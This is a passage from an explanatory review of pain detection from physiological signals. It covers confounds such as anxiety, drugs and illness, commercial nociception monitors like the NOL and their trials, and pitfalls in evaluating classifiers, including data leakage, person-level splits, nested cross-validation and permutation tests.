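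| Size of quick rises | 0.08 µS | 0.91 µS | 0.62 µS | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The size of quick rises in skin conductance appears to detect pain almost perfectly in some comparisons, but it does less well when pain is compared with responses to a sad film. In that comparison, the slowly changing level of skin conductance does little better than guessing.

Jang and colleagues suggest that other measures, such as heart rate, could distinguish pain from sadness. Heart rate was 2.6 beats per minute higher during the sad film than with the painful cuff. But it was also 3.0 beats per minute higher during the neutral film than with the uninflated cuff, so the difference probably comes from watching a film instead of a plus sign on a screen. The finger pulse shrank in both painful conditions, but the cuff was on the same arm as the pulse sensor and would have reduced blood flow to the hand even if it hadn't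 hurt.

Researchers can match painful and painless stimuli more closely with heat, because they can apply both to the same skin. In *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain*, skin conductance was significantly higher during painful heat than during painless heat. This is good evidence that skin conductance responds to more than touch, although the painful heat was also more intense. The response to painful heat was smaller after volunteers had looked at a happy face than after a sad, pained or neutral one. Skin conductance alone cannot show whether the happy face reduced the pain or made people calmer.

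Expecting pain is enough to produce a skin conductance response. *Virtual reality to understand pain-associated approach behaviour* describes a virtual world in which volunteers' steps led at random to either painful or neutral heat. Their skin conductance responded even on the steps that led to neutral heat.

Peitzsch and colleagues trained separate classifiers for pain and for anxiety about coming pain. Volunteers watched a ten-second countdown, then either received ten seconds of electrical stimulation or touched a grill of warm and cold bars that creates an illusion of pain. The pain classifier used the stimulation period to detect at least medium pain, and the anxiety classifier used the countdown. Their best AUCs were 0.89 for pain and 0.88 for anxiety. Both relied heavily on quick changes in skin conductance, so the same rise would push one towards "pain" and the other towards "anxiety".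 The team did not train a classifier to tell pain from anxiety.

The volunteers' anxiety ratings often did not match their behaviour, so the team labelled anxiety by how much the previous stimulus had hurt. The anxiety classifier may therefore have detected arousal left over from that pain. The final analysis also used only 20 of the 80 volunteers, because the team removed those who had reported little or no anxiety.

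For electrical stimulation, the best classifiers predicted the strength of the current with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) but predicted the volunteers' pain reports with only 81%. The team concludes that the signals may reflect the stimulus better than the pain it causes. The gap may also arise because every volunteer received the two strongest levels last, so a slow drift in the signals could have helped the classifiers identify those levels.

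Kong and colleagues used a stricter control in 49 dental patients. A dentist touched teeth with a cotton pellet cooled by a refrigerant spray, and the pain-free cases were tests that the patient did not feel, as is typical when the tissue inside the tooth is dead. Patients expected possible pain in every test, so expectation alone could not separate the classes. The classifier reached 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity, which is better evidence than a comparison with rest. But patients raised a hand whenever they felt something, and the movement or the decision to signal may have changed the recordings. Mild responses were much harder to identify, and a three-category version of the classifier recognised only 36 of 85.

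### Drugs and illnesses that break the link

Researchers usually exclude people whose autonomic responses are unusual. Peitzsch and colleagues excluded volunteers with heart problems or nerve pain and those taking opioids or benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. Kong and colleagues excluded patients who took drugs with anticholinergic side effects or had undergone surgery on their sympathetic nerves. Many non-verbal patients would fail these criteria, for reasons that affect the signals in different ways:

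| Drug or condition | Mechanism | Likely effect on the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | Block the heart's receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline | Heart rate rises less with pain, but sweating still increases |
| Vasopressors, such as noradrenaline | Narrow blood vessels directly | The finger pulse is already small, and a higher dose can look like pain |
| Opioids | Relieve pain, but also slow breathing and the heart | A patient can look calm while still in pain |
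| Sedatives, such as propofol | Reduce sympathetic activity, often without relieving much pain | Weaker responses to the same stimulus |
| Anticholinergic drugs, such as atropine | Block acetylcholine at the sweat glands and in the heart | Skin conductance stays flat, and the heart can speed up without pain |
| Autonomic failure, for example from diabetes or Parkinson's disease | Damages the nerves to the sweat glands, vessels or heart | Little or no response to pain |
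| Irregular heart rhythm | Changes the gaps between beats for reasons unrelated to arousal | Variation between beats loses its meaning, and pulse height fluctuates |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection | Widens vessels and speeds up the heart and breathing | Can look like constant pain and leaves less room for a further rise |
| Movement | Shifts the sensors and takes effort | False responses and missing data |

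*Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* notes that blood loss and the patient's position on the operating table also affect heart rate and blood pressure.

Developers can subtract each patient's resting values to correct for a slow resting heart rate on beta-blockers, but this cannot restore a response that a drug has blocked. An older person with dementia who takes an anticholinergic drug for bladder problems might have almost no skin-conductance response to a broken hip, and a classifier would probably output "no pain".

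A classifier could also infer pain that a patient does not feel, because sensors can detect a strong autonomic response when there is no pain. In people with a spinal cord injury high in the back or neck, for example, a pressure sore or full bladder below the injury can trigger a dangerous rise in blood pressure, even if they feel nothing there.

Peitzsch and colleagues warn that poor contact between the electrodes and the skin can imitate a real response, and that software can detect such segments but the information in them is lost. Movement can disrupt this contact, and patients may move more when they are in pain, so discarding these segments could remove many of the painful ones. When a ventilator fully controls a patient's breathing, the breathing rate reflects the ventilator's settings instead of the patient's state.

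### Nociception monitors in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists already use commercial monitors that are built on these signals and meant to help them choose opioid doses during surgery. *Nociception monitors in 2024* (ASRA Pain Medicine News, 2024) lists the four most common, including the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and the NOL, which Shahiri and colleagues tested in intensive care.

The NOL's finger probe also contains a motion sensor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the monitor in 2023 for adults under general anaesthesia. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*, a reading above 25 for more than a minute may mean the patient needs more pain relief.

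The manufacturer tested the index against the combined index of stimulus and analgesia (CISA), a reference based on the strength of the surgical stimulus and the amount of opioid in the body. To pass, the index needed an AUC of 0.85 for telling nociception from its absence. Its average reading also had to be highest when a doctor inserted a breathing tube, lower at a surgical cut, and lowest with a harmless stimulus or none. The index met every criterion on recordings that the manufacturer had not used for training.

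Later studies support the index as a measure of nociception. *Analysis of the Effects of Epidural Anesthesia on the Nociception Level Index* found that the index fell after local anaesthetic given near the spinal cord blocked signals from the surgical wound, while heart rate and blood pressure did not change significantly. But the anaesthetic may also have lowered the index directly by blocking sympathetic nerves to the hand. In *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, the index rose after harmful stimuli in intensive-care patients, including deeply sedated patients on muscle-blocking drugs, in whom nurses cannot judge pain from behaviour. In *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery*, the probe that measures the index gave usable recordings in roughly 85% of patients and failed mainly in those with irregular heartbeats, very small hands or severe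 obesity.

The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) uses only the heartbeat. The heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out, mainly because of the vagus nerve. The ANI turns the size of this variation into a score from 0 to 100. A low score suggests that nociception has reduced parasympathetic activity. Researchers have commonly tested the index by checking whether it falls during the more harmful steps of surgery. Atropine blocks the vagus nerve's effect on the heart, so it can lower the score without any change in nociception.

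### Does monitoring reduce opioid use or pain?

If the NOL helps anaesthetists give the right dose, patients should wake with less pain or need less opioid. The FDA relied on two trials in abdominal surgery, SOLAR and Abdomi-NOL. Later trials included one in breast surgery (*Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course*) and one in laparoscopic endometriosis surgery (reported in ReachMD's *Nociception-Guided Opioids In Laparoscopic Endometriosis Surgery*, 2026). Each trial compared NOL-guided dosing with usual care.

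| Surgery | Patients | Result with NOL guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal (SOLAR) | 50 | Pain 1.6 points lower out of 10 for up to 90 minutes after surgery |
| Abdominal (Abdomi-NOL) | 75 | Pain 1.5 points lower for up to 90 minutes |
| Abdominal (another trial, stopped early because a benefit looked unlikely) | 72 | More of the opioid fentanyl during surgery (median 500 compared with 300 micrograms), no difference in pain over the first hour |
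| Breast | 58 | Less opioid during surgery, no difference in nausea or in readiness to leave the recovery room |
| Suspected endometriosis | 111 | No significant difference in opioid use or pain |

van der Wal, Meijer and colleagues (2023), in *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor*, pooled SOLAR and Abdomi-NOL and found 70% fewer patients with severe pain in the NOL group. This is a substantial benefit, but it comes from 125 patients and from researchers who had run the trials. The trial that stopped early involved similar surgery and did not confirm it, although its NOL group spent less time with readings above 25.

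Reviews that combine more trials are less favourable. *Does nociception level index-guided opioid administration reduce intraoperative opioid consumption?* (Karakaya, Darçın and colleagues, 2024) combined nine trials with 519 patients. Opioid use during surgery was 0.26 standard deviations lower with the NOL, but the confidence interval ran from 0.82 lower to 0.30 higher. Results varied so much between trials that the predicted effect in a future trial ranges from a very large decrease to a very large increase.

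*Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing as Individualised Postoperative Pain* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of nociception monitors. Its pooled analysis of the randomised trials found no significant effect on pain, opioid use or opioid side effects in the first 24 hours after surgery. *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), which covered several monitors including the ANI and NOL, also found limited benefit for patients.

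A monitor can detect nociception accurately without improving these outcomes, because anaesthetists may already choose good doses. Other painkillers given to every patient can also hide a small difference.

### Why success under anaesthesia is not evidence of detecting pain

A patient under adequate general anaesthesia does not feel the surgeon's cut, so a rise in the NOL at that moment reflects nociception without felt pain. The index's better results under anaesthesia therefore cannot show that it detects pain.

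Lower pain scores after surgery don't show that a monitor used during the operation measures pain. Nociception during an operation can make the nervous system more sensitive, and opioids can keep working after the patient wakes. An anaesthetist who responds to nociception could therefore reduce later pain even if the monitor gives no information about what the patient feels. *Intraoperative Nociception Monitoring Using the NoL Index*, which recorded peaks in the index when surgeons inserted screws and implants during spinal surgery, states that its results do not validate the index as a substitute for pain.

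In awake people, nociception usually causes pain, so an index of nociception should correlate with pain ratings. This may explain why conscious patients in Shahiri and colleagues' study had higher readings when they reported more pain. It also makes it reasonable to use such an index as a warning in patients who cannot report pain, even though nociception and pain can occur separately.

The FDA calls the NOL an "adjunctive pain measurement device", although it authorised the device to assess nociception. The rules that the FDA (2026) published in June for this type of device require manufacturers to evaluate which types of pain the device covers and to warn users about illnesses and treatments that could mask pain or make readings inaccurate.

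### Combining several sensors

Developers often combine sensors to improve accuracy. *Multimodal BVP and Respiration for Automated Pain Recognition with Hankel-FCN* (Becchetti, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% accuracy from combined pulse and breathing data from AI4Pain, compared with 58% for pulse alone and 53% for breathing alone. In Kong and colleagues' dental study, balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 67% without skin conductance and to 71% without the heartbeat intervals.

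A simple model shows why combining sensors helps and where it stops helping. Suppose each sensor's reading is

reading = pain + arousal + noise

where arousal means arousal from causes other than pain. It is the same for all the sensors, while the noise is different for each. Averaging n sensors gives

variance of the error = variance of arousal + (variance of noise / n)

Adding sensors shrinks only the last term. In the next table, pain raises every reading by 1 unit, and each sensor's error has a variance of 2. In the middle column, all of that variance comes from independent noise. In the last column, half of it comes from arousal that affects all the sensors.

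| Number of sensors | AUC if all error is independent | AUC if half the error is shared arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

If arousal affects every sensor in the same proportion, the AUC cannot exceed 0.76, however many sensors the developers add. Real sensors respond to arousal in different proportions, so the limit is less strict, but pulse, sweat and heart rate all depend on the sympathetic nervous system. Adding fNIRS may not solve the problem, because its signal includes skin blood flow, which the same system controls.

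If arousal always accompanies pain in the training data, as it does when the pain-free recordings are made at rest, each added sensor helps the classifier detect arousal. The resulting rise in laboratory accuracy is misleading, because at the bedside the classifier would raise false alarms for frightened patients with greater confidence.

Sensors that measure a confound directly are more useful. The NOL's motion sensor can identify readings that movement has disturbed, and a thermometer could help a classifier allow for fever. A classifier could also learn patterns that distinguish pain from fear, but only if its training data include people who are frightened but not in pain.

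## Cross-validation and small test sets

An accuracy figure also depends on how developers divide their recordings into training and test data. Pain datasets are small (65 people in AI4Pain, 87 in BioVid), so many developers use cross-validation instead of keeping a large group of people for a final test. They train on part of the data, test on the rest, and rotate until they have tested on every recording once. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, 2026) reviewed programs that detect pain from faces and found that most studies relied on cross-validation within a single dataset.

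A cross-validated score can be too high because of data leakage, meaning that information from the test data was used in training. When few people took part, the score can also be too high or too low by chance.

### Splitting by trial or by person

Suppose developers have 36 recordings from each of 65 people. In a trial-level split, they shuffle the recordings and divide them into, say, ten parts, so almost everyone has recordings in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, they train on 64 people, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on everyone. Of the two, only this method matches what happens when a nurse attaches the sensors to a new patient.

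Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the difference with an imaginary program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. If nine of the slow healthy person's recordings are in the training data, the program classifies the tenth correctly because nobody else walks at that speed. It can score 100% this way by recognising individuals. If the test instead holds out all ten recordings from each person in turn, the program misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing.

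Someone with Parkinson's disease has it in every recording, so recognising the person gives the diagnosis. Pain comes and goes, so recognising the person isn't enough to detect it, but it can still help. One volunteer's heart rate might be 55 at rest and 65 in pain, and another's 75 at rest and 85 in pain, so no single cut-off works for both. A flexible classifier trained on recordings from both could tell them apart by the shape of their pulse waves and apply a different cut-off to each, but it would have no cut-off for a new patient.

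Three studies have measured how much a trial-level split inflates accuracy. Saeb and colleagues used a phone's motion sensors to detect which of six activities, such as sitting or climbing stairs, a person was doing. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues trained neural networks to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and to detect epileptic seizures (*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, 2024). Aggul studied EEG from children with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and adults with and without Parkinson's disease (*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, 2026).

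| Task | People | Accuracy, split by recording | Accuracy, split by person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (Saeb and colleagues) | 30 | 98% | 93% | 17% |
| Alzheimer's disease (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Seizures (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% | 50% |
| ADHD (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% | 50% |
| Parkinson's disease (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% | 50% |

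Seizures are the closest comparison to pain because they also come and go within one person. The inflation for seizures was 14 points, much less than for the three diagnoses but still about half of the classifier's apparent advantage over guessing. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a different seizure pattern for each person, or that pieces of the same seizure were in both the training and the test data. Both could happen with pain. The activity results show that the problem is worst in the smallest studies. With only two people, accuracy was 98% when Saeb and colleagues split by recording and 73% when they split by person.

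Trial-level splits used to be common. Saeb and colleagues found that 28 (45%) of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions had split by recording. Those studies reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for studies that split by person. The studies had different tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Brookshire and colleagues could confirm the absence of leakage in only 17 of 63 EEG studies that used neural networks. *A benchmarking framework for improving machine learning with fNIRS neuroimaging data* (Benerradi, 2023) tested six types of classifier on five public datasets and found that most performed worse than expected once the evaluation was unbiased.

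*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports that classifiers using hand-made features lost more than 24 points of accuracy when the data were split by person, while a small neural network still reached 72.7%. The paper used the same recordings of 121 children as Aggul's ADHD study, so it does not independently confirm Aggul's result.

In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Max Little disputes that splitting by person solves the problem. He argues that people's signals often differ so much that a held-out person is unlike anyone in the training data. A poor score may then mean that the training data lacked similar people. He also points out that a confound can survive the split. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age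 and still score well on new people from the same dataset. He suggests trying both splits and looking for the cause of any gap between their scores.

Little's point about confounds is correct. In the 2019 fNIRS study, stimulus length probably varied with the label similarly for everyone, so a person-level split would not expose this confound. His point about unusual people is a weaker objection for pain classifiers, because a hospital needs to know if a classifier fails on people unlike its training group. In their reply, Saeb's group expressed doubt about start-ups built on trial-level results.

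Training and testing on recordings from the same person is legitimate when the classifier will later be used on that person. For example, a patient could rate some painful stimuli before planned surgery, and developers could adjust a classifier to those ratings before sedation. They should then test it on later recordings from that patient, because a random selection would let the classifier train on recordings made after some of those it is tested on. This isn't possible for newborns or people who arrive unconscious, because they have never given a rating that could serve as a label.

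### Leakage during data preparation

Test data can also leak into training when developers segment, scale or select the data before splitting the recordings into training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. They describe eight types, from having no test data to testing on people unlike those the conclusions are about, and several can occur in a pain study.

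Developers often cut the signal into overlapping windows to get more training examples. Two ten-second windows that start five seconds apart share half their readings, and two that start one second apart share 90%. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier is tested partly on readings it was trained on. Brookshire and colleagues note that treating each EEG channel as a separate example has a similar effect, since the same brain activity reaches several electrodes. Keeping all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set prevents both problems.

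Developers usually scale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these two numbers from everyone, the people in the test set slightly influence the training data. Developers can avoid this by using only the people in the training set.

Scaling each person by their own average, as Aggul did, avoids leakage between people and removes differences such as a naturally slow heart rate. But the average uses the whole recording, including readings taken after the moment being classified. In a laboratory session with a fixed mix of rest and shocks, a person's average is a good reference for telling the two apart. At the bedside, a classifier has only the readings so far, and if a patient has been in pain since admission, their average already includes the pain.

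Balancing the categories can also cause leakage. AI4Pain has far more shocks than resting baselines, so a developer might even them out by copying the resting recordings or generating slightly altered versions. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if the developer does this before splitting the data, identical or nearly identical recordings can end up in both the training and test sets.

Selecting features before splitting the data is probably the most damaging of these mistakes. Suppose a developer has 40 recordings, half of them made during pain, and 1,000 features that have nothing to do with pain. By chance, about ten of the features will have a correlation with the labels stronger than 0.4. If the developer picks those ten using all 40 recordings and then cross-validates, the features will seem to work on the held-out recordings because the developer used those recordings to choose them.

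In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases with 50 random features, kept about ten of the features, and trained classifiers to separate two equal groups. Because the features were random, an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Result on meaningless data |
|---|---|
| Select features and tune settings on all the data, then cross-validate | Well above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 cases |
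| Select features on all the data, tune settings on training data only | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
| Select features on training data only, tune settings on all the data | Close to 50%, but often slightly above it for the more flexible classifier |
| Select and tune on training data only | No consistent difference from 50% |

Tuning means choosing the settings a classifier does not learn for itself, such as how tightly it may fit the training examples. If developers try many settings and keep the one with the best score on the test folds, part of that score is luck. In the experiment by Vabalas and colleagues, tuning added less bias than feature selection did, but they caution that it could matter more in studies that rely less on selecting features. The bias grew when they tried more settings for the flexible classifier or gave either classifier more features.

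Vabalas and colleagues found that, among 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Leakage may help explain this, because it inflates accuracy most in small studies. But journals may also publish small studies mainly when the results are impressive, and large studies usually include more varied participants, which makes the task harder.

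### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation prevents leakage from selection and tuning by placing one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the classifier, and the outer one scores it. With AI4Pain's 65 people, it could work like this:

1. Divide the people into five groups of 13.
2. Set one group aside and use none of its data in steps 3 to 5.
3. Divide the other 52 people into four groups of 13. For each candidate (a combination of features, classifier and settings), train on three groups and score on the fourth. Rotate and average the four scores. Recalculate the scaling and the feature selection each time, from the three training groups only.
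4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.
5. Train it again on all 52 people, recalculating the scaling and features from those 52.
6. Score it once on the 13 people from step 2.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each of the other groups and average the five scores.

With 20 candidates, this takes 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 training runs. Someone who skips the outer loop and reports the best average from step 4 is reporting the same score that was used to choose the winning candidate.

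The final average describes the whole procedure, not one classifier, because each round may choose a different candidate. To get a classifier for use, the developers run steps 3 to 5 once more on all 65 people. If the classifiers chosen in the five rounds use very different features, the data cannot support a claim that one set of features is a marker of pain, even if all five score well.

The test groups should not be too small. Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation tests on one person at a time, so each round gives a very noisy score. In his debate with Little, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux recommends holding out 10 to 20% of the data and repeating the split many times. This makes the result depend less on any single split, though it does not add people to the dataset.

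### How the 2019 fNIRS study chose its best result

The 94% score for telling apart mild and severe heat and cold pain shows how these problems can combine. Fernandez Rojas and colleagues randomly assigned 13 of their 18 volunteers to training and kept five for the final score. Within the training group, they cross-validated by leaving out one person at a time. Because both splits were by person, the classifier could not raise its score by recognising people it had trained on.

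The weakness is in how the team chose its best classifier. It ranked its 69 features by usefulness in three ways. For each ranking, it started with the top feature, added one feature at a time, and scored seven classifiers at every step. That makes 3 × 7 × 69 = 1,449 configurations, and 94.17% is the highest score among them. By the team's description, the scores come from the five held-out people, so it used the same five people's data to choose the best configuration and to evaluate it. The team also does not report whether it ranked the features using only the 13 training volunteers. If it used all 18, information from the test set also leaked into the feature selection.

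By a rough calculation, selecting the best of 1,449 configurations cannot alone explain a score of 94%. Each volunteer received 12 stimuli, so five people provide 60 trials. With four equally common categories, a program that guesses gets about 15 of them right. The best of 1,449 independent guessing programs would get about 27 right, or 45%. The real configurations shared most of their features, so they were far from independent, and selecting the best of them would raise the score less.

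Picking the best configuration could still have raised the reported accuracy several points above the true accuracy. If every configuration had a true accuracy of 86%, and their scores varied as much as those of 20 independent configurations, the best would score about 94% on 60 trials. The study contains a hint of a gain of this size: the same type of classifier reached 94.17% with 25 chosen features and 88.41% with all 69. Some of that difference may come from dropping useless features, and the study cannot separate this benefit from luck.

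The 94.17% score cannot be a share of 60 trials, because 56 correct answers would give 93.3% and 57 would give 95.0%. The best scores for the three support vector machines all match whole numbers out of 360, with 94.17% equal to 339 correct. The best scores for the other four classifiers match whole numbers out of 396. The team calculated features separately for each of 24 light channels, so it may have scored pieces of trials, such as single channels, and may have tested the two groups of classifiers on different pieces. With each person's data kept in either the training set or the test set, this does not leak information, but it makes a test on five people look much larger than it was.

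Any five volunteers could also be unusually easy or hard to classify, and the study reports results for only one of the 8,568 ways to choose five people from 18. Nested cross-validation with one person left out at a time would have tested all 18. It would have required 18 × 17 × 1,449, or about 443,000, small training runs, which is feasible for classifiers this simple.

### Why 432 trials are not 432 independent tests

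Even a test without any leakage gives only an estimate. Researchers express its precision with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated studies. For accuracy p measured on n independent trials, it extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The test group in the 2025 AI4Pain competition had 12 people with 36 trials each, for a total of 432 trials. At an accuracy of 40%, the formula gives a margin of ±4.6 percentage points, or an interval of about 35% to 45%.

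This is too narrow, because trials from one person are not independent. If someone's skin barely sweats, the classifier will probably fail on many of their trials. The within-person correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two results from the same person are than two results from different people. For m trials per person, the variance of that person's average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

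design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The factor arises because each trial's result is correlated with those of the other m − 1 trials from the same person. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 36 trials per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75. The 432 trials are then as informative as about 157 independent ones. The interval widens to ±7.7 points, or about 32% to 48%, which includes the 33% chance level for three categories.

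Even a correlation of 0.05 means here that the classifier's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The accuracy of Brown and colleagues' fMRI classifier ranged from 61% to 100% across individuals, so differences of this size are plausible. With 12 people, a stricter calculation that allows for uncertainty about the spread between them gives about ±8.6 points.

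Adding people narrows the interval much more than adding trials. The table keeps accuracy at 40% and the correlation at 0.05:

| People | Trials per person | Total trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 432 | ±7.7 points |
| 12 | 360 | 4,320 | ±6.4 points |
| 36 | 12 | 432 | ±5.8 points |
| 120 | 36 | 4,320 | ±2.4 points |

Testing ten times as many people narrows the interval by more than two thirds, but running ten times as many trials on the same 12 people barely narrows it.

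Researchers can use a bootstrap to avoid assuming a correlation. They draw people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, until they have a group of the original size, then calculate the accuracy. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Aggul did this for an ADHD classifier that scored 73.4% and got an interval from 65.6% to 80.4%. The interval was this wide because the dataset's 15,014 windows came from only 121 children. Treating all the windows as independent would have given an interval that extended less than one percentage point on each side.

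### Validation and test scores in the AI4Pain baseline

For example, the organisers of the 2025 competition published baseline scores for entrants to beat on the three-category task. The scores came from a simple classifier that used basic statistical features. The organisers trained it on some of the volunteers and scored it on two other groups of 12. One was a validation group that entrants could use while developing their programs, and the other was the final test group.

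| Signal | 12 validation people | 12 test people |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 45.60% | 38.50% |
| Pulse | 56.25% | 45.69% |
| Breathing | 49.07% | 45.68% |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 37.26% | 36.78% |
| All four combined | 52.77% | 52.30% |

The pulse classifier lost more than ten points between two groups of volunteers from the same laboratory. If the 432 trials in each group were independent, a gap above about 6.7 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If trials from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, that threshold would rise to about 11 points, so the drop could be due entirely to which 12 people were in each group.

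Pulse had the highest validation score of the five, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly lucky, so its score was more likely to drop on the test group. A developer relying on the validation group would have used pulse alone. The combination of all four signals scored almost seven points higher than pulse on the test group, though that comparison is noisy too. All five scores fell, which suggests that the test group may also have been somewhat harder to classify.

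### Error bars in published studies

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) estimates how far a cross-validated accuracy typically is from the true one. Varoquaux generated artificial data on which a classifier had a true accuracy of 75%, cross-validated it on small samples, and then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined these simulations with results from real brain scans to produce the following rule of thumb for two equally common categories, in which about nine in ten results fall within the range given.

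| Cases | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Varoquaux's error ranges assume independent cases, and he warns that errors can be larger when cases are correlated. If trials from the same volunteer had a correlation of 0.05, the 60 trials from the 2019 fNIRS study's five test volunteers would be equivalent to about 39 independent ones. Errors are smaller when accuracy is very high. By Varoquaux's best-case calculation, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would usually score between 80% and 97% on 30 cases.

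He found similar errors in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. Each program received one score on 30 people and another on 28, and the two scores often differed, by up to about 15 points.

Many papers report a spread such as "79% ± 4%", where the second number comes from the variation between cross-validation folds. This spread understates the uncertainty because the folds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals calculated this way were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been.

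Small samples also make it easier to get a misleadingly good result by trying different methods. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in half of the sessions, so no method should have done better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, the best combination reached 71%. A researcher who tried them all and published only that one would have reported an effect that does not exist.

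Cital Duarte, Borrego and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Data Analysis Framework for Pain Prediction in Physical Rehabilitation*, recorded heart rate, heart rate variability and blood oxygen from 25 patients during exercise sessions. They tried three ways of handling missing readings. Replacing them with zeros gave 97.77% accuracy in detecting low pain, while deleting them gave the most balanced results, at 76.64%. The team reports both figures and recommends different versions for different purposes. But the higher figure covers only low pain, which included ratings of zero, and high pain was rare. If that figure is the share of low-pain cases that the program found, a program that always output "low pain" would score 100%.

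### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures what a method scores when there is nothing to find. The researchers shuffle the labels, so that any link between signals and pain disappears, and run the whole analysis again. They repeat this, say, 999 times and count how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

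If 9 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, p = 10/1,000 = 0.01.

A permutation test is reliable only if researchers shuffle labels within each person and give all the windows from one stimulus the same label, so that the shuffled data have the same correlations as the real data. For each shuffle, they must also repeat every step that used the labels, including feature selection, tuning and choosing the best result. If they shuffle only at the end, the test doesn't account for their having picked the best of several results.

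For the 2019 fNIRS study, a full permutation test would run all 1,449 configurations on each shuffled dataset and record the best score each time. These scores would show how much choosing the best configuration raises a chance-level score, without assuming, as the 45% estimate does, that the configurations are independent. The test would also reveal leakage from ranking the features on all 18 volunteers, because the classifiers would then score well on shuffled data too.

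Permutation tests are underused. Varoquaux estimated from a rough count of search results that only 15% of fMRI decoding studies used them. A low p-value indicates that the signals contain some information about the labels, but with enough data, a classifier that is right 40% of the time with three categories can pass and still be useless to a nurse. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and confounds such as stimulus duration, so a classifier that detects duration instead of pain would pass easily.

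### What cross-validation can still show

Testing once on a separate group is cleaner than cross-validation, but with 65 people it leaves little data for either development or testing. Setting aside 12 people leaves 53 for development and gives an interval of ±7.7 points at 40% accuracy. Cross-validation tests all 65, and the same calculation gives about ±3.3 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the classifiers trained in different rounds share most of their data, but cross-validation still gives a more precise estimate. In Vabalas and colleagues' experiments, nested cross-validation was as unbiased as a separate test set, even with small samples.

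Varoquaux defends cross-validation despite finding that its errors can be large. Statistical formulas can estimate whether a model is too complex for its data, but they rely on assumptions about how the data are distributed. Cross-validation doesn't need those assumptions because it tests predictions on data the model was not fitted to. He sees its large errors as a reason to collect or share more data, since a better classifier or a cleverer split cannot remove them.

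Cross-validation can also compare two classifiers on the same people. An unusually difficult person lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores is often estimated more precisely than either score. Developers can use this to check whether adding brain signals to skin conductance improves accuracy. They can also train a classifier on 20, 40 and 60 people in turn. If accuracy on new people is still rising at 60, the classifier needs more data. If it has levelled off, more volunteers of the same kind probably won't help.

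If a classifier scores no better than guessing on held-out people from its own laboratory, with the same sensors and stimuli, there is little reason to try it in intensive care. A good score only justifies testing it next on people from another place or patient group.

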